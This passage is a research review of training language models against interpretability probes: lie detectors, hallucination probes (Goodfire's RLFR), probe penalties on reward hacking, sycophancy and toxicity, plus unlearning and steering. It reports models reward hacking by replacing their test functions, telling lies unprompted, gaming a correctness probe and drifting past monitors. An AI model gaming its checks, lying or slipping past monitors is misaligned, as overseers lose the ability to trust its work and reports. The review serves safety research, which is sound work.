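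SOLiD-Defer differs from the standard version only in counting false positives against honest answers. In Cundy and Gleave's first test, deception rose again at true positive rates above 90%, where false positives became common, and one model at 95% lied much more than the others. They suspected that the reward model had learned something about the detector from the wrongly flagged answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues did not find this effect. On Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, both versions ended with roughly 10–20% undetected deception at TPRs of 90% and above, and removing the experts caused no statistically significant increase. One reason is that the detector made few mistakes on DolusChat. For the smaller model, it wrongly flagged only about 10% of honest answers even with a threshold low enough to catch every lie. But the two versions also performed similarly with a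 detector that was trained on other data and flagged about half of the honest answers. The team guesses that plainly honest answers may still receive higher rewards on average than ambiguous ones, which would push the model towards honesty despite the noise.

### Detectors trained on other data

Detection is unusually easy on DolusChat because the detector is trained on the same kind of conversations that it later labels. A company may have no verified lies from the task it cares about. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore trained detectors on two other datasets, MASK and TrueFalseFacts, and used those detectors to label DolusChat. MASK contains about 1,000 situations that pressure a model to lie, and TrueFalseFacts contains 612 simple statements, half of them false.

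The trained models told about as many undetected lies as before, but the detectors wrongly flagged many more honest answers. The table shows false positive rates with the threshold set to catch 90% of lies.

| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43–67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | – |

Out of 100,000 honest answers, the best detector in the table would send 300 to the experts, and the worst at least 43,000. With the worst detector, a company might as well pay experts to check everything. These figures also somewhat overstate how well the transferred detectors would perform in practice, because a developer needs verified lies from a task to set a threshold that catches 90% of the lies in it, and a company in this position doesn't have them.

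A similar problem arose even when the subject stayed the same. The replies in DolusChat came mostly from frontier models and were short and clean. When the team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model on its own answers to the same prompts, a detector fitted to the original replies wrongly flagged more than half of the truthful answers at high true positive rates. Fitting the detector to the model's own answers largely solved this. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that developers should invest in broad, representative training data for the detector before anything else.

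### Lies that nobody asked for

To build a dataset from the models' own answers, the team had to make the models lie, usually by instructing them to be deceptive. In a minority of cases, a model lied without being told to. The detector separated the instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but it caught only 9% of the spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from the 70-billion-parameter model. When comparing a spontaneous lie with a truthful answer to the same prompt, the detector often did little better than chance.

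Hollinsworth and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the spontaneous lies were subtle. Some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so the judge may have mislabelled a few. But a company trains against deception to prevent spontaneous lies, and those may well be subtle.

Work from the UK's AI Security Institute points to the same difficulty. Its researchers tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When they prompted the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But on 13 reasoning models that the researchers trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse.

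Fitting a new probe after training did not catch the missed lies either. Hollinsworth and colleagues fitted one to the activations of the trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models and found the same rates of undetected deception as with the original probe. This is reassuring because it suggests that the models had not hidden their lies by shifting their activations, but it is a problem for auditors that a new probe fitted to the same labelled examples seems to miss the same lies.

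DolusChat is also a poor test of whether a developer needs internal measures. Every lie in it contradicts something in the conversation, so Hollinsworth and colleagues expect a monitor that reads the text to outperform a probe. Probes should have their greatest advantage when the information that exposes a lie is only inside the model, but verified lies of that kind are the hardest to find.

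## What happened when probes were used against hallucination, reward hacking and toxicity?

Lies that a model tells without being told to are hard to find and verify, which limits what experiments with lie detectors can show. Hallucination (claims that a model invents), reward hacking and toxicity are easier to check without a probe, because a grader can look up a factual claim, run a program against its tests or classify a comment as toxic. Researchers can therefore find out whether training on a probe changed the behaviour or only the probe's score, and they have done this for all three faults on models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters.

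### How Goodfire trained a model to repair its own claims

Checking the facts in a long answer takes a person or a large model with web search, and reinforcement learning requires checking many thousands of answers. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire replaced most of this checking with probes, in a method called "reinforcement learning from feature rewards" (RLFR). They applied it to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, using LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and biography. They kept 999 questions for testing.

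First they needed labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and used web search to decide whether each was supported. It also judged Gemma's attempts to repair unsupported claims. Prasad and colleagues fitted four probes to imitate these verdicts, and then ran the following loop:

1. Gemma answers a question, and a probe goes through the answer token by token to find where each factual claim begins and ends.
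2. Another probe estimates the probability that Gemma invented the claim. On validation data its AUC was 0.94.
3. If the probability is high, Gemma gets the claim back in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short text to that effect.
4. A third probe scores the text if it is a retraction, and a fourth if it is a correction. During training, both read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma.
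5. The score, multiplied by ratings for legibility and relevance, becomes the reward.

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because the model only has to identify the doubtful claim and admit that it is unsure. To prevent Gemma from learning only to retract, the team added a constraint that pushed it towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The training ran for 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search to provide the rewards would have cost about $344,000 for the first 300 steps. The probes cost about $3,800, roughly 1/90 as much.

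### What the 58% consists of

Goodfire's headline result is that RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of this reduction depends on running the probes while the finished model answers questions. If the original Gemma invented 100 claims, the full system would leave 42, for three reasons:

- The trained model invents 10 fewer claims even with no probes running.
- Another 35 never appear because the system inserts corrections and retractions into the answer as Gemma writes it. Later sentences then don't build on the earlier mistake, and the model may also become more cautious.
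- The corrections and retractions themselves resolve a net 13.

The first figure, a 10% reduction, is the only one that describes the trained model alone. It was a side effect, since the training rewarded Gemma for repairing claims in a separate context, not for avoiding them. The reduction is modest, but it suggests that Gemma learned something more general than how to write good retractions.

Some of the rest of the reduction needed no training. When the team ran the same probes on the original Gemma and inserted its untrained corrections, hallucinations fell by about 31%, the same reduction the trained model achieved with nothing inserted. Training therefore accounts for at most about half of the 58%. The full system also had Gemma write 32 candidate repairs for each flagged claim, and the reward probes picked one. Using the first attempt instead made the result only slightly worse.

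At test time, the probes caught 56% of the claims that the trained model invented, and 85% of their flags were correct. Gemma then corrected 22% of the caught claims, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%. The system therefore resolved about a third of the claims that the model still invented after training.

Prasad and colleagues tested whether reading Gemma's activations worked better than simply asking it which repairs were good. They had the original Gemma write up to 256 repairs for each flagged claim, then chose among them using either the reward probes or Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. The repairs chosen with the probes were successful nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a repair that its written grades did not reflect.

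The trained model did not reduce hallucinations in unhelpful ways, such as by claiming less. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by two points. In rare cases, inserting repeated or severe corrections caused the rest of the answer to degenerate.

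### Could the probes still be used after RLFR?

The two probes that find and classify claims were never part of the reward, so training put no direct pressure on them. To test the two reward probes, Prasad and colleagues used their scores to choose among 32 repairs, and compared choices based on the trained model's own activations with choices based on the frozen copy's. The shares of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, though the comparison used a single training run.

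This is good news for developers who want to reuse a reward probe as a monitor, but the test was easy. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so they only had to keep working despite the ordinary changes from 360 steps of training. The result does not show what would have happened if the probes had read the model being trained.

Gemma could still have learned to write text that misleads the probes, but Gemini's verdicts suggest that it mostly did not. The share of repairs that Gemini judged successful rose during training, mostly by step 300. If Gemma had only learned to mislead the probes, the probe scores would have risen without that improvement. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so a mistake it makes consistently could pass both checks. The team audited a sample of verdicts by hand to reduce this risk.

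Goodfire has since reproduced RLFR on Silico, its platform for training and inspecting models, and described the reproduction when it announced a private beta for language models in 2026. A second success makes a fluke less likely, but Goodfire ran both experiments and has a commercial interest in the result. It advertises the method's low cost next to Silico on its home page, *Understand and debug your AI model*. Silico's research agent costs $1,000 a month, according to *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer.

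### A second test on hallucination went worse

Wong and colleagues also used a probe against hallucination, with very little effect. They trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people, rewarding the number of facts, the share that were true, and the quality of the writing. The model learned to add many facts, even though a smaller share were true, because this raised its total reward.

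A reward penalty from a probe did not reduce hallucination. The team then made the probe flag more responses, replaced the hardest subjects with easier ones, and dropped flagged responses from training instead of penalising them. Together, these changes reduced hallucination by only 9 points, and two of them, using easier subjects and dropping responses, made the result slightly worse. In the same project, using a capable language model to judge the text reduced hallucination by 86 points.

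Part of the problem was the probe, which caught 68% of hallucinations in the data used to fit it but only about 30% of those that appeared as the behaviour spread during training.

RLFR worked where the biography experiment did not, and the two gave the model different incentives. In the biography task, each invented fact raised one part of the reward, and the penalty had to outweigh that gain. In RLFR, nothing rewarded the model for inventing claims, and a model that did not know the right answer could still get a good reward by retracting. Goodfire also had a larger model, probably better probes, and a frozen copy of the model for the probes to read. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but it does show that RLFR's success depended on more than having a hallucination probe.

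### Reward hacking: the first experiment

The strongest-looking result for a plain reward penalty came from a small experiment that Wong, Engels and Nanda described in *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post that preceded their larger study of November 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let the model replace the function meant to test its code. The original model hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 80 to 100 steps of training without safeguards, hacking was the dominant behavior in every run, and the finished models hacked 79% of test problems.

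The team compared several monitors, each over three runs with different random seeds. One was a logistic regression probe with an AUC of 0.99 before training. The team simulated others by taking the true labels for whether each response was a hack and flipping some at random, so that the monitor was right 90% or 70% of the time. When a monitor flagged a response, the model lost as much reward as a correct solution would earn.

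| Monitor, used as a reward penalty | Accuracy during training | Runs that hacked | Average hacking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 80% | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Perfect monitor with random errors | 90% | 1 of 3 | 15% |

The less accurate monitor did better. Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe might detect precursors of hacking and so discourage the behaviour before it is complete.

The explanation may be simpler, because accuracy means something different in the two rows. A run produced 51,200 responses (200 steps with 256 responses each), so an accuracy of 80% means about 10,000 mistakes. No run with the probe penalty contained more than three hacks, so virtually all of those mistakes were false positives. The probe flagged about one in five non-hacking responses, although its threshold was meant to flag one in twenty. Its accuracy is evidence that it flagged too many responses,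 but almost no evidence of how many hacks it would have missed. A language model used as a judge fits the same pattern. Its accuracy during training was only about 50%, yet it caught 85% to 95% of hacks and still gave some protection when used as a penalty.

The artificial monitor, by contrast, missed one hack in ten by design, and the post includes the arithmetic of what that allows. A correct solution earned 3.5, including 0.5 for valid formatting, and a wrong one earned only the 0.5. A hack that the monitor caught also ended up with 0.5, and one that it missed earned the full 3.5. On average, a hack therefore earned

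$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than a wrong answer. On problems the model could not solve, hacking still paid, and in one run of the three it spread. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. This failure came from the size of the penalty, and it has no bearing on whether probes are better than other monitors.

### Where were the signs of evasion?

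*Steering RL Training* also contains signs that models had learned to evade their monitors, but these come from different runs than the ones where the probe penalty never failed. The team tested each monitor as a filter too, dropping flagged responses from training without penalising them. One of the three runs that used a probe this way ended in hacking. The signs of evasion come from that run and from one that used the language-model judge as a filter. At one point the main text attributes the probe evasion to a penalty run, but the appendix places it in the filter run, and only the appendix's version fits the reported results.

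In that run, the probe's accuracy started high and then fell sharply. As it fell, the probe flagged more responses, eventually over half. This left few for the model to learn from, so the hacks the probe missed came to dominate each update. By the end, the style of the model's responses had also changed in ways that were more common among the missed hacks. Across all runs that ended in hacking, monitors lost about 16 points of accuracy between the first ten steps and the last ten, while in the other runs accuracy fell slightly or rose.

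Wong and colleagues call this suggestive and say they had too few runs to conclude more. Even when training doesn't reward evasion, a monitor can lose accuracy because training has made the model's responses unlike the ones the monitor was fitted to.

### The larger study was less encouraging

In the 2026 study, the team trained for 400 steps with ten seeds per condition. This time, most runs with a plain probe penalty ended in reward hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems than the untrained one. In another reversal, artificial monitors with random errors, at 70% or 90% accuracy, did as well as or better than probes and judges that had been at least as accurate before training.

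Random errors do less harm because the model cannot learn when they will occur. With a penalty equal to the correctness reward and 90% accuracy, the average reward was 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt, so honesty was the better strategy across typical problems. A real probe tends to repeat its mistakes on similar responses, so a model that finds one can exploit it repeatedly.

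Another important change was the probe's training data. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of the same kind of hack in the same environment, while the 2026 probe was trained on other datasets, which is closer to the situation of a developer who doesn't yet know what the model will exploit. When Wong and colleagues fitted a third probe to hacks from three of their own unmonitored runs, it suppressed hacking again. But they tested it on an easier set of problems than their standard one, and easier problems reduce hacking by themselves, so the probe may not account for all of the reduction.

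The team used the third probe to repeat the three runs that had supplied its data, then used it in seven runs with new seeds. Hacking stayed low in both groups. The activations did not drift in the repeated runs, but they did in the new ones, where the probe scored the same text 0.32 lower on average on the trained model's activations than on the original model's. This drift was at least as large as the 0.24 seen with the general probe, which had failed to stop the hacking.

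A penalty can therefore reduce the behaviour it targets and still damage the probe. A developer who checked only behaviour would have seen ten good runs and missed that the probe had become a less reliable monitor in seven of them. The 2025 experiment could not have revealed this, because it measured the probe's accuracy on whatever the model wrote, and a model that writes almost no hacks leaves almost none for the probe to miss. A model might also score lower on a probe for cheating because what it classifies as cheating has changed, so this kind of drift isn't necessarily concealment.

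Results for text judges raise a similar concern about keeping a second monitor in reserve. In the first three judge runs, the judge used for the penalty lost 43 points of accuracy, and three other judges not used in training lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all of the judges had scored about the same beforehand.

The coding task is a limited test of internal measures because anyone can tell from the program whether it replaced its own tests. A post about a similar experiment, *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, argues that the hacks that emerge in such settings are mostly lazy and obvious, and that the hidden ones for which a probe would be most useful almost never occur during training. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies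 reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time.

### Sycophancy, an early case and a recent one

In 2024, before most of this debate, Papadatos and Freedman used linear probe penalties to make language models less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Wehner and Fritz cite this work as early evidence that penalising a probe's score can change unwanted behaviour.

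Wong and colleagues revisited sycophancy using patients' medical questions. They added a leading question to each, and half of these suggested a wrong diagnosis. The model earned a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. The model learned during training to agree with the patient, even though this was never the best strategy.

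A plain probe penalty had no effect on sycophancy. With a lower threshold, easier questions, and the removal of flagged responses from training, sycophancy fell by 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the misleading incentive, while the share of correct answers fell by about one point. The same changes did almost nothing for biographies, so a method that works for one behaviour needs to be tested again on another.

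### Toxicity: the surprise in the control group

Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO on preference labels from either a toxicity probe or a text classifier. They then tested two kinds of probe that had not influenced the training: held-out probes fitted to the original model, and retrained probes fitted to the model after DPO.

| Source of the DPO labels | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
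|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | – | – |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Both methods made the model less toxic, and the classifier did so slightly better. The last two columns show that the classifier run left probes in the worst condition, the opposite of what we would expect if using a probe in training is what ruins probes. Even the probe that had supplied the labels still had an AUC of 0.977 after training.

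The probes did not stay accurate even though all of them were kept out of training, which complicates the case for held-out checks. A developer who trains only on outputs could be wrong to assume that the reserved probes still work, and would need to test them on fresh labelled examples to find out.

Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the gap between the classifier and the single probe is three replies. One AUC figure also looks odd. In the classifier run, a probe fitted to the trained model's current activations scored 0.770, against 0.866 for one fitted to the original model, though the newer probe should do at least as well. A shortage of toxic examples might explain this, since a model with a toxicity rate of 11% produces about 55 toxic replies in 500, compared with about 115 for the original model.

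The choice of classifier may also have contributed to the probes' loss of accuracy. The same text classifier was used to choose the baseline's training pairs, measure the final toxicity and label the examples for the probes. Training against it probably removed the replies it scored as clearly toxic, leaving borderline ones that are harder for any probe to separate. The probes would then have become less accurate because the task was harder, not because training had disturbed the model's representation of toxicity.

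Wehner and Fritz can't tell whether DPO with a probe removed toxic processing from the model, or made the replies polite while leaving that processing in place and readable. The second outcome would be acceptable to an auditor, since the probe would still detect the problem, but it would mean that the training had changed the model less than the toxicity rate suggests.

### Toxicity: a penalty in the loss did little

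In the other half of the experiment, the researchers added a probe penalty to the loss while training the model to reproduce toxic comments. Fine-tuning without the penalty raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%. With the penalty, the share rose to 35%, whether the researchers used one probe or ten.

A three-point difference on 100 prompts is within the noise. In a separate set of runs, Wehner and Fritz measured a toxicity rate of 40% for fine-tuning without a penalty, two points from their main result. In those runs they also varied the weight of the penalty from 1 to 1,000 and tried three ways of combining ten probes. The twelve combinations gave toxicity rates between 32% and 42%, with no steady improvement as the weight increased. If the penalty had much effect on behaviour, making it a thousand times heavier should have visibly changed the results.

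The probes still worked fairly well after this, possibly because many directions in the activations carry information about toxicity. Ten probes fitted to different samples of 500 replies pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

### A correctness probe as the whole reward

The clearest failure comes from a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). Yeung and Ramaswamy trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining three or four numbers to reach a target. A simple program can check any answer. They fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the model's reasoning, and it predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.98.

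They then removed the checking program from the reward and put the probe's score in its place. For about 30 steps little went wrong. After that the two measures separated:

| Training step | Average probe score | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

Accuracy fell by 25 points while the probe's score was nearly perfect. A second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, got worse from the beginning.

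The probe had learned to detect a certain tidy style of reasoning that tended to precede correct answers in the data used to fit it. Under normal training, about 15% of responses showed that style strongly, and its correlation with correctness was 0.32. By the end of the second run, every response showed it and the correlation had fallen to 0.03, which is an almost pure case of causal Goodhart.

Yeung and Ramaswamy took the activations from a separate copy of the model, but this did not prevent any of this behavior. They updated the copy with the latest weights each round. Even a frozen copy would probably not have helped much, because the main exploit was in the text.

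RLFR also relied on probes for its information about truth, but it didn't collapse. This may be because Gemma could always retract a claim when it had no good answer, whereas a model that can't solve the puzzle has no honest way to earn a high score. The Stanford model was also much smaller, and its reward had no equivalent of Goodfire's ratings for legibility and relevance.

The same project tested gentler uses of the probe. In one, the reward was the probe's score multiplied by the checking program's score, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. Accuracy did not collapse and ended 2.8 points higher than after training with the program alone, but the difference was not significant under the stricter of two tests. In another, the probe's scores were used to select which half of the responses to learn from. This gave a gain of 1.5 points, which was also not significant.

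The largest gains came from leaving the probe out of training and using it to check answers. When the model wrote 16 answers to each puzzle and the probe picked one, accuracy rose from 55% to 67%. When the model answered only the half of the puzzles on which the probe was most confident, 98% of its answers were correct. Keeping the probe as a check was clearly the better choice for this probe and this task, although picking among 16 answers takes 16 times as much computation per puzzle for as long as the model is in use.

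### The results together

Drift figures are average changes in the probe's score caused by changed activations.

| Task | How the probe entered training | Model size | Effect on behaviour | Probe afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination in long answers, Prasad and colleagues | Reward, read from a frozen copy | 12B | 10% fewer from training alone, 58% fewer with probes and repairs at test time | Chose repairs equally well from the trained model's activations |
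| Hallucination in biographies, Wong and colleagues | Reward penalty; later, dropping flagged responses | 4B | None; later, 9 points less | Caught about 30% of new cases, down from 68% on its own data |
| Sycophancy in medical answers, Wong and colleagues | Reward penalty; later, dropping flagged responses | 4B | None; later, 22 points less | – |
| Reward hacking in code, *Steering RL Training* | Reward penalty, probe fitted to the same kind of hack | 4B | No hacking in 3 runs | Almost no hacks left to test it on |
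| Reward hacking in code, Wong and colleagues | Reward penalty, probe fitted to other data | 4B | Most of 10 runs hacked | Drift of −0.24 |
| Reward hacking in code, Wong and colleagues | Reward penalty, probe fitted to the same hack | 4B | Hacking suppressed | Drift of −0.32 in new runs, none in repeated ones |
| Toxic replies, Wehner and Fritz | Labels for DPO | 1B | From 23% to 14% | Retrained probes: AUC 0.926, against 0.770 after DPO with a text classifier |
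| Toxic replies, Wehner and Fritz | Loss penalty | 1B | 35%, against 38% without it | Retrained probes: AUC 0.973, against 0.958 without the penalty |
| Arithmetic puzzles, Yeung and Ramaswamy | Entire reward | 0.5B | Correct answers fell from 57% to 32% | Average score of 0.99 with two thirds of answers wrong |

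## Do representation penalties and steering during training avoid the problem?

When the loss or reward includes a probe's score, a model can do better in training by lowering that score without behaving better. Other methods use a model's internals in training but never score its answers. Developers can set target values for the activations on certain texts, alter the activations while the model trains, or use them to choose the training data. These methods don't reward a model for scoring low on a probe, so probes might keep working, but hardly anyone has tested this.

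### Representation penalties

A representation penalty is a term in the training loss that depends on the activations but involves no probe. Developers have used such penalties for unlearning, which means trying to take dangerous knowledge out of a model that acquired it in pretraining. In 2024 Li and colleagues introduced a method of this kind called RMU, together with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) summarises how RMU works: training moves the activations for text on the hazardous subject towards a random direction, and keeps the activations for other text as they were. As a formula, the loss is

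$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\,\|h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\|^2.$$

$h_\theta$ stands for the activations at one layer of the model being trained, $h_0$ for those of the original model, $u$ for a random vector of length 1, and $c$ for the distance to move along it. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly training preserves the model's behavior on the text it should retain.

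The "forget" term is zero only if every token of hazardous text has the same activation, $c\,u$. A probe at that layer could then easily detect hazardous text but could not identify which facts the text was about. The "retain" term should protect probes for other subjects, because it keeps the activations they use close to their original values.

The formula doesn't refer to the weights that store the knowledge, so training can lower the loss by disrupting the model's processing of hazardous text while leaving the stored facts in place. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, concluded that RMU mostly works this way, by filling the residual stream with "junk" on hazardous subjects.

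### Did unlearning remove the knowledge?

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic examined public models that other teams had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

In the usual test, a model chooses among four lettered answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Some of the unlearned models scored close to that. But a model can fail to pick the right letter and still give the right answer the highest probability, so Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*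 (2026).

Shone and Dunlap also compared individual neurons in the unlearned models with the same neurons in the original ones. Each neuron is a single unit of an MLP layer and adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The comparison suggested that some methods disrupt the model's computation on the subject, while others let the model reach the answer partway through its layers but suppress it near the output. Training had produced this effect, and the models were not feigning ignorance, as 新智元 points out.

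If training suppresses an answer only near the output, an auditor could probably still find it with a probe on the middle layers. But a probe fitted to the original model may fail on exactly the texts where the auditor needs it if training disrupts the computation earlier.

Unlearning methods in general have this weakness, not only representation penalties. The methods tested include gradient ascent, which makes hazardous text less probable without setting a target for the activations. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says the field cannot certify that any deployed method has removed knowledge rather than concealed it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites a growing body of work in which later training undid the removal.

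Neurons have a practical advantage over probes for this kind of check because they need no labelled examples. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on narrow data can change its behavior much more broadly. For example, a model that learns to give dangerous medical advice may also become malicious in conversations unrelated to medicine, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025 to prevent such side effects. CAFT removes the unwanted concept from the model during training so that the model has to learn the task another way.

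Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the task, run the original and the copy on the same text, and record how their activations differ.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the difference.
3. Have a person or another model read the passages that most strongly activate each direction, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
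4. Fine-tune the original model with those directions removed from the residual stream.
5. Stop removing them once training is over.

If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are the selected directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the removal is

$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^\top h.$$

If there are two activations, $h = (3, 4)$, and the concept is in the first, removing the component along $Q$ leaves $(0, 4)$. Backpropagated gradients pass through the same operation and also lose their component along $Q$, so training gets no signal at that layer about what to write in those directions.

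Riché and colleagues, at the Center on Long-Term Risk, compared CAFT with other methods in nine set-ups. In each, the training data showed one trait the model should learn and one it should not. In one set-up, the data contained reckless advice on extreme sports in French, and the model was meant to learn to answer in French without becoming malicious. For CAFT, they collected activations on 512 prompts and extracted five candidate directions at each of three layers. A language model then rated how relevant each direction was to the unwanted concept, and they removed those scoring at least 70 out of 100.

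On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two traits than preventative steering, but the confidence intervals were wide and the ranking varied a lot between set-ups. Riché and colleagues were also testing a method of their own. They changed CAFT's first step by taking the activation differences from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, which they expected to isolate the concept better. The comparison therefore doesn't test the original version of CAFT.

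Unlike a loss penalty, CAFT does not push the activations to evade a probe that reads the removed directions, because it deletes whatever lies along them. But the unwanted trait still helps the model fit the training data, so the model may learn to express it through the remaining directions, where a probe along $Q$ would miss it. If the task has an easier solution that doesn't involve the trait, the model will probably learn that instead, and the probe should still work. The removal is also incomplete, because layers between the three affected ones can still write to the concept's directions and read from them.

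Riché and colleagues scored what the trained models wrote. Those scores cannot distinguish a model that never learned a trait from one that represents it elsewhere and rarely shows it. Researchers could test this directly with little work by fitting a probe before training, applying it after training to responses that show the trait, and comparing the results with those from a model fine-tuned without CAFT.

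### Preventative steering

Preventative steering adds the unwanted concept during training, the opposite of CAFT. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in 2025 with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. As Lambert explains, a persona vector is the difference between the average activations for responses that show the trait and for responses that don't, and researchers can extract one from a plain description of the trait. In Riché and colleagues' version, the model answers each of 50 questions ten times under each instruction in five opposed pairs, for up to 5,000 responses per vector.

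During fine-tuning, every forward pass adds the vector $v$ to the residual stream at one layer:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

After training, developers stop adding it. Pushing a model towards sycophancy to make it less sycophantic sounds perverse, but a one-number example shows the logic. Let $s$ be the amount of sycophancy that the weights produce, starting at 0, and let the training data call for an amount of 3. The loss is then

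$$(s + \alpha - 3)^2.$$

Without steering, training raises $s$ to 3. With $\alpha = 3$, the vector already supplies all the sycophancy in the data, so the loss and its gradient are zero and $s$ stays at 0. With $\alpha = 1$, training raises $s$ to 2 to make up the difference. With $\alpha = 5$, training lowers $s$ to −2 to offset the excess, and the finished model is less sycophantic than when it started.

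Riché and colleagues found some support for this explanation in tests of their own method, which supplies the trait through a small set of extra weights instead of a vector. In most set-ups, attaching those weights lowered the loss at the start of training, as expected if the weights already account for part of the data. Random weights of the same size did not suppress the trait.

Real traits are more complicated than the example. A steering vector adds the same amount at every token, but sycophancy shows up in some sentences and not in others. The weights can still learn whatever part of the trait the vector doesn't supply.

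### What preventative steering costs

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three open models on data full of either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering coefficients from 0 to 3. Without steering, fine-tuning raised the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows how much of the trait remained at the highest coefficient, and how often the models complied with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

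| Model | Trait in the data | Trait remaining with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% | 12% |
| Llama, 8B | Hallucination | 95% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen, 7B | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen, 7B | Hallucination | 77% | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen, 14B | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen, 14B | Hallucination | 70% | 91% | 6% |

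Steering only partly suppressed the traits, and it barely reduced hallucination in Llama. Stronger steering might have suppressed them more. Riché and colleagues got better results with a coefficient of 5 than with 1, though on different traits and data.

The hallucination vector affected refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the fall in harmful compliance came at coefficients up to 1.25, where the models still showed more than 96% of the hallucination trait. Tang and colleagues point out that the hallucination data had badly weakened refusal, so steering may mostly have prevented that damage.

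For sycophancy, the changes were small and inconsistent across benchmarks. On the larger Qwen model, harmful compliance did not change on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on a second benchmark, and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. General knowledge scores on MMLU never changed by more than 2.1 points in any series of runs, and the answers stayed coherent. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have concluded that steering had no side effects. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

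Persona vectors can also serve as monitors, because a model's activations along the vector indicate how strongly it shows the trait. But if the weights learned the part of the trait that the vector did not supply, the original vector could well miss the sycophancy that remained after steering. Tang and colleagues measured behaviour and capability, but not the vector's accuracy as a monitor.

### One measurement of what steering does to a direction

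*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, comes closest to measuring readability. It uses Dolci, an open preference dataset used to train the Olmo 3 models. DPO on Dolci makes models better at most things but also more willing to comply with harmful requests, and the team tried to use steering to strengthen refusal instead.

Their first version steered the model while it processed the preferred responses, and it worked poorly. To find out why, they added the refusal vector to the finished models at increasing strengths. In an ordinary model, the refusal rate rises along an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. The vector had less effect in the models trained with steering. They then computed a new refusal vector from those models, and it was also weaker than normal, though by less. A change in the refusal direction could therefore explain only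 part of the lost effect.

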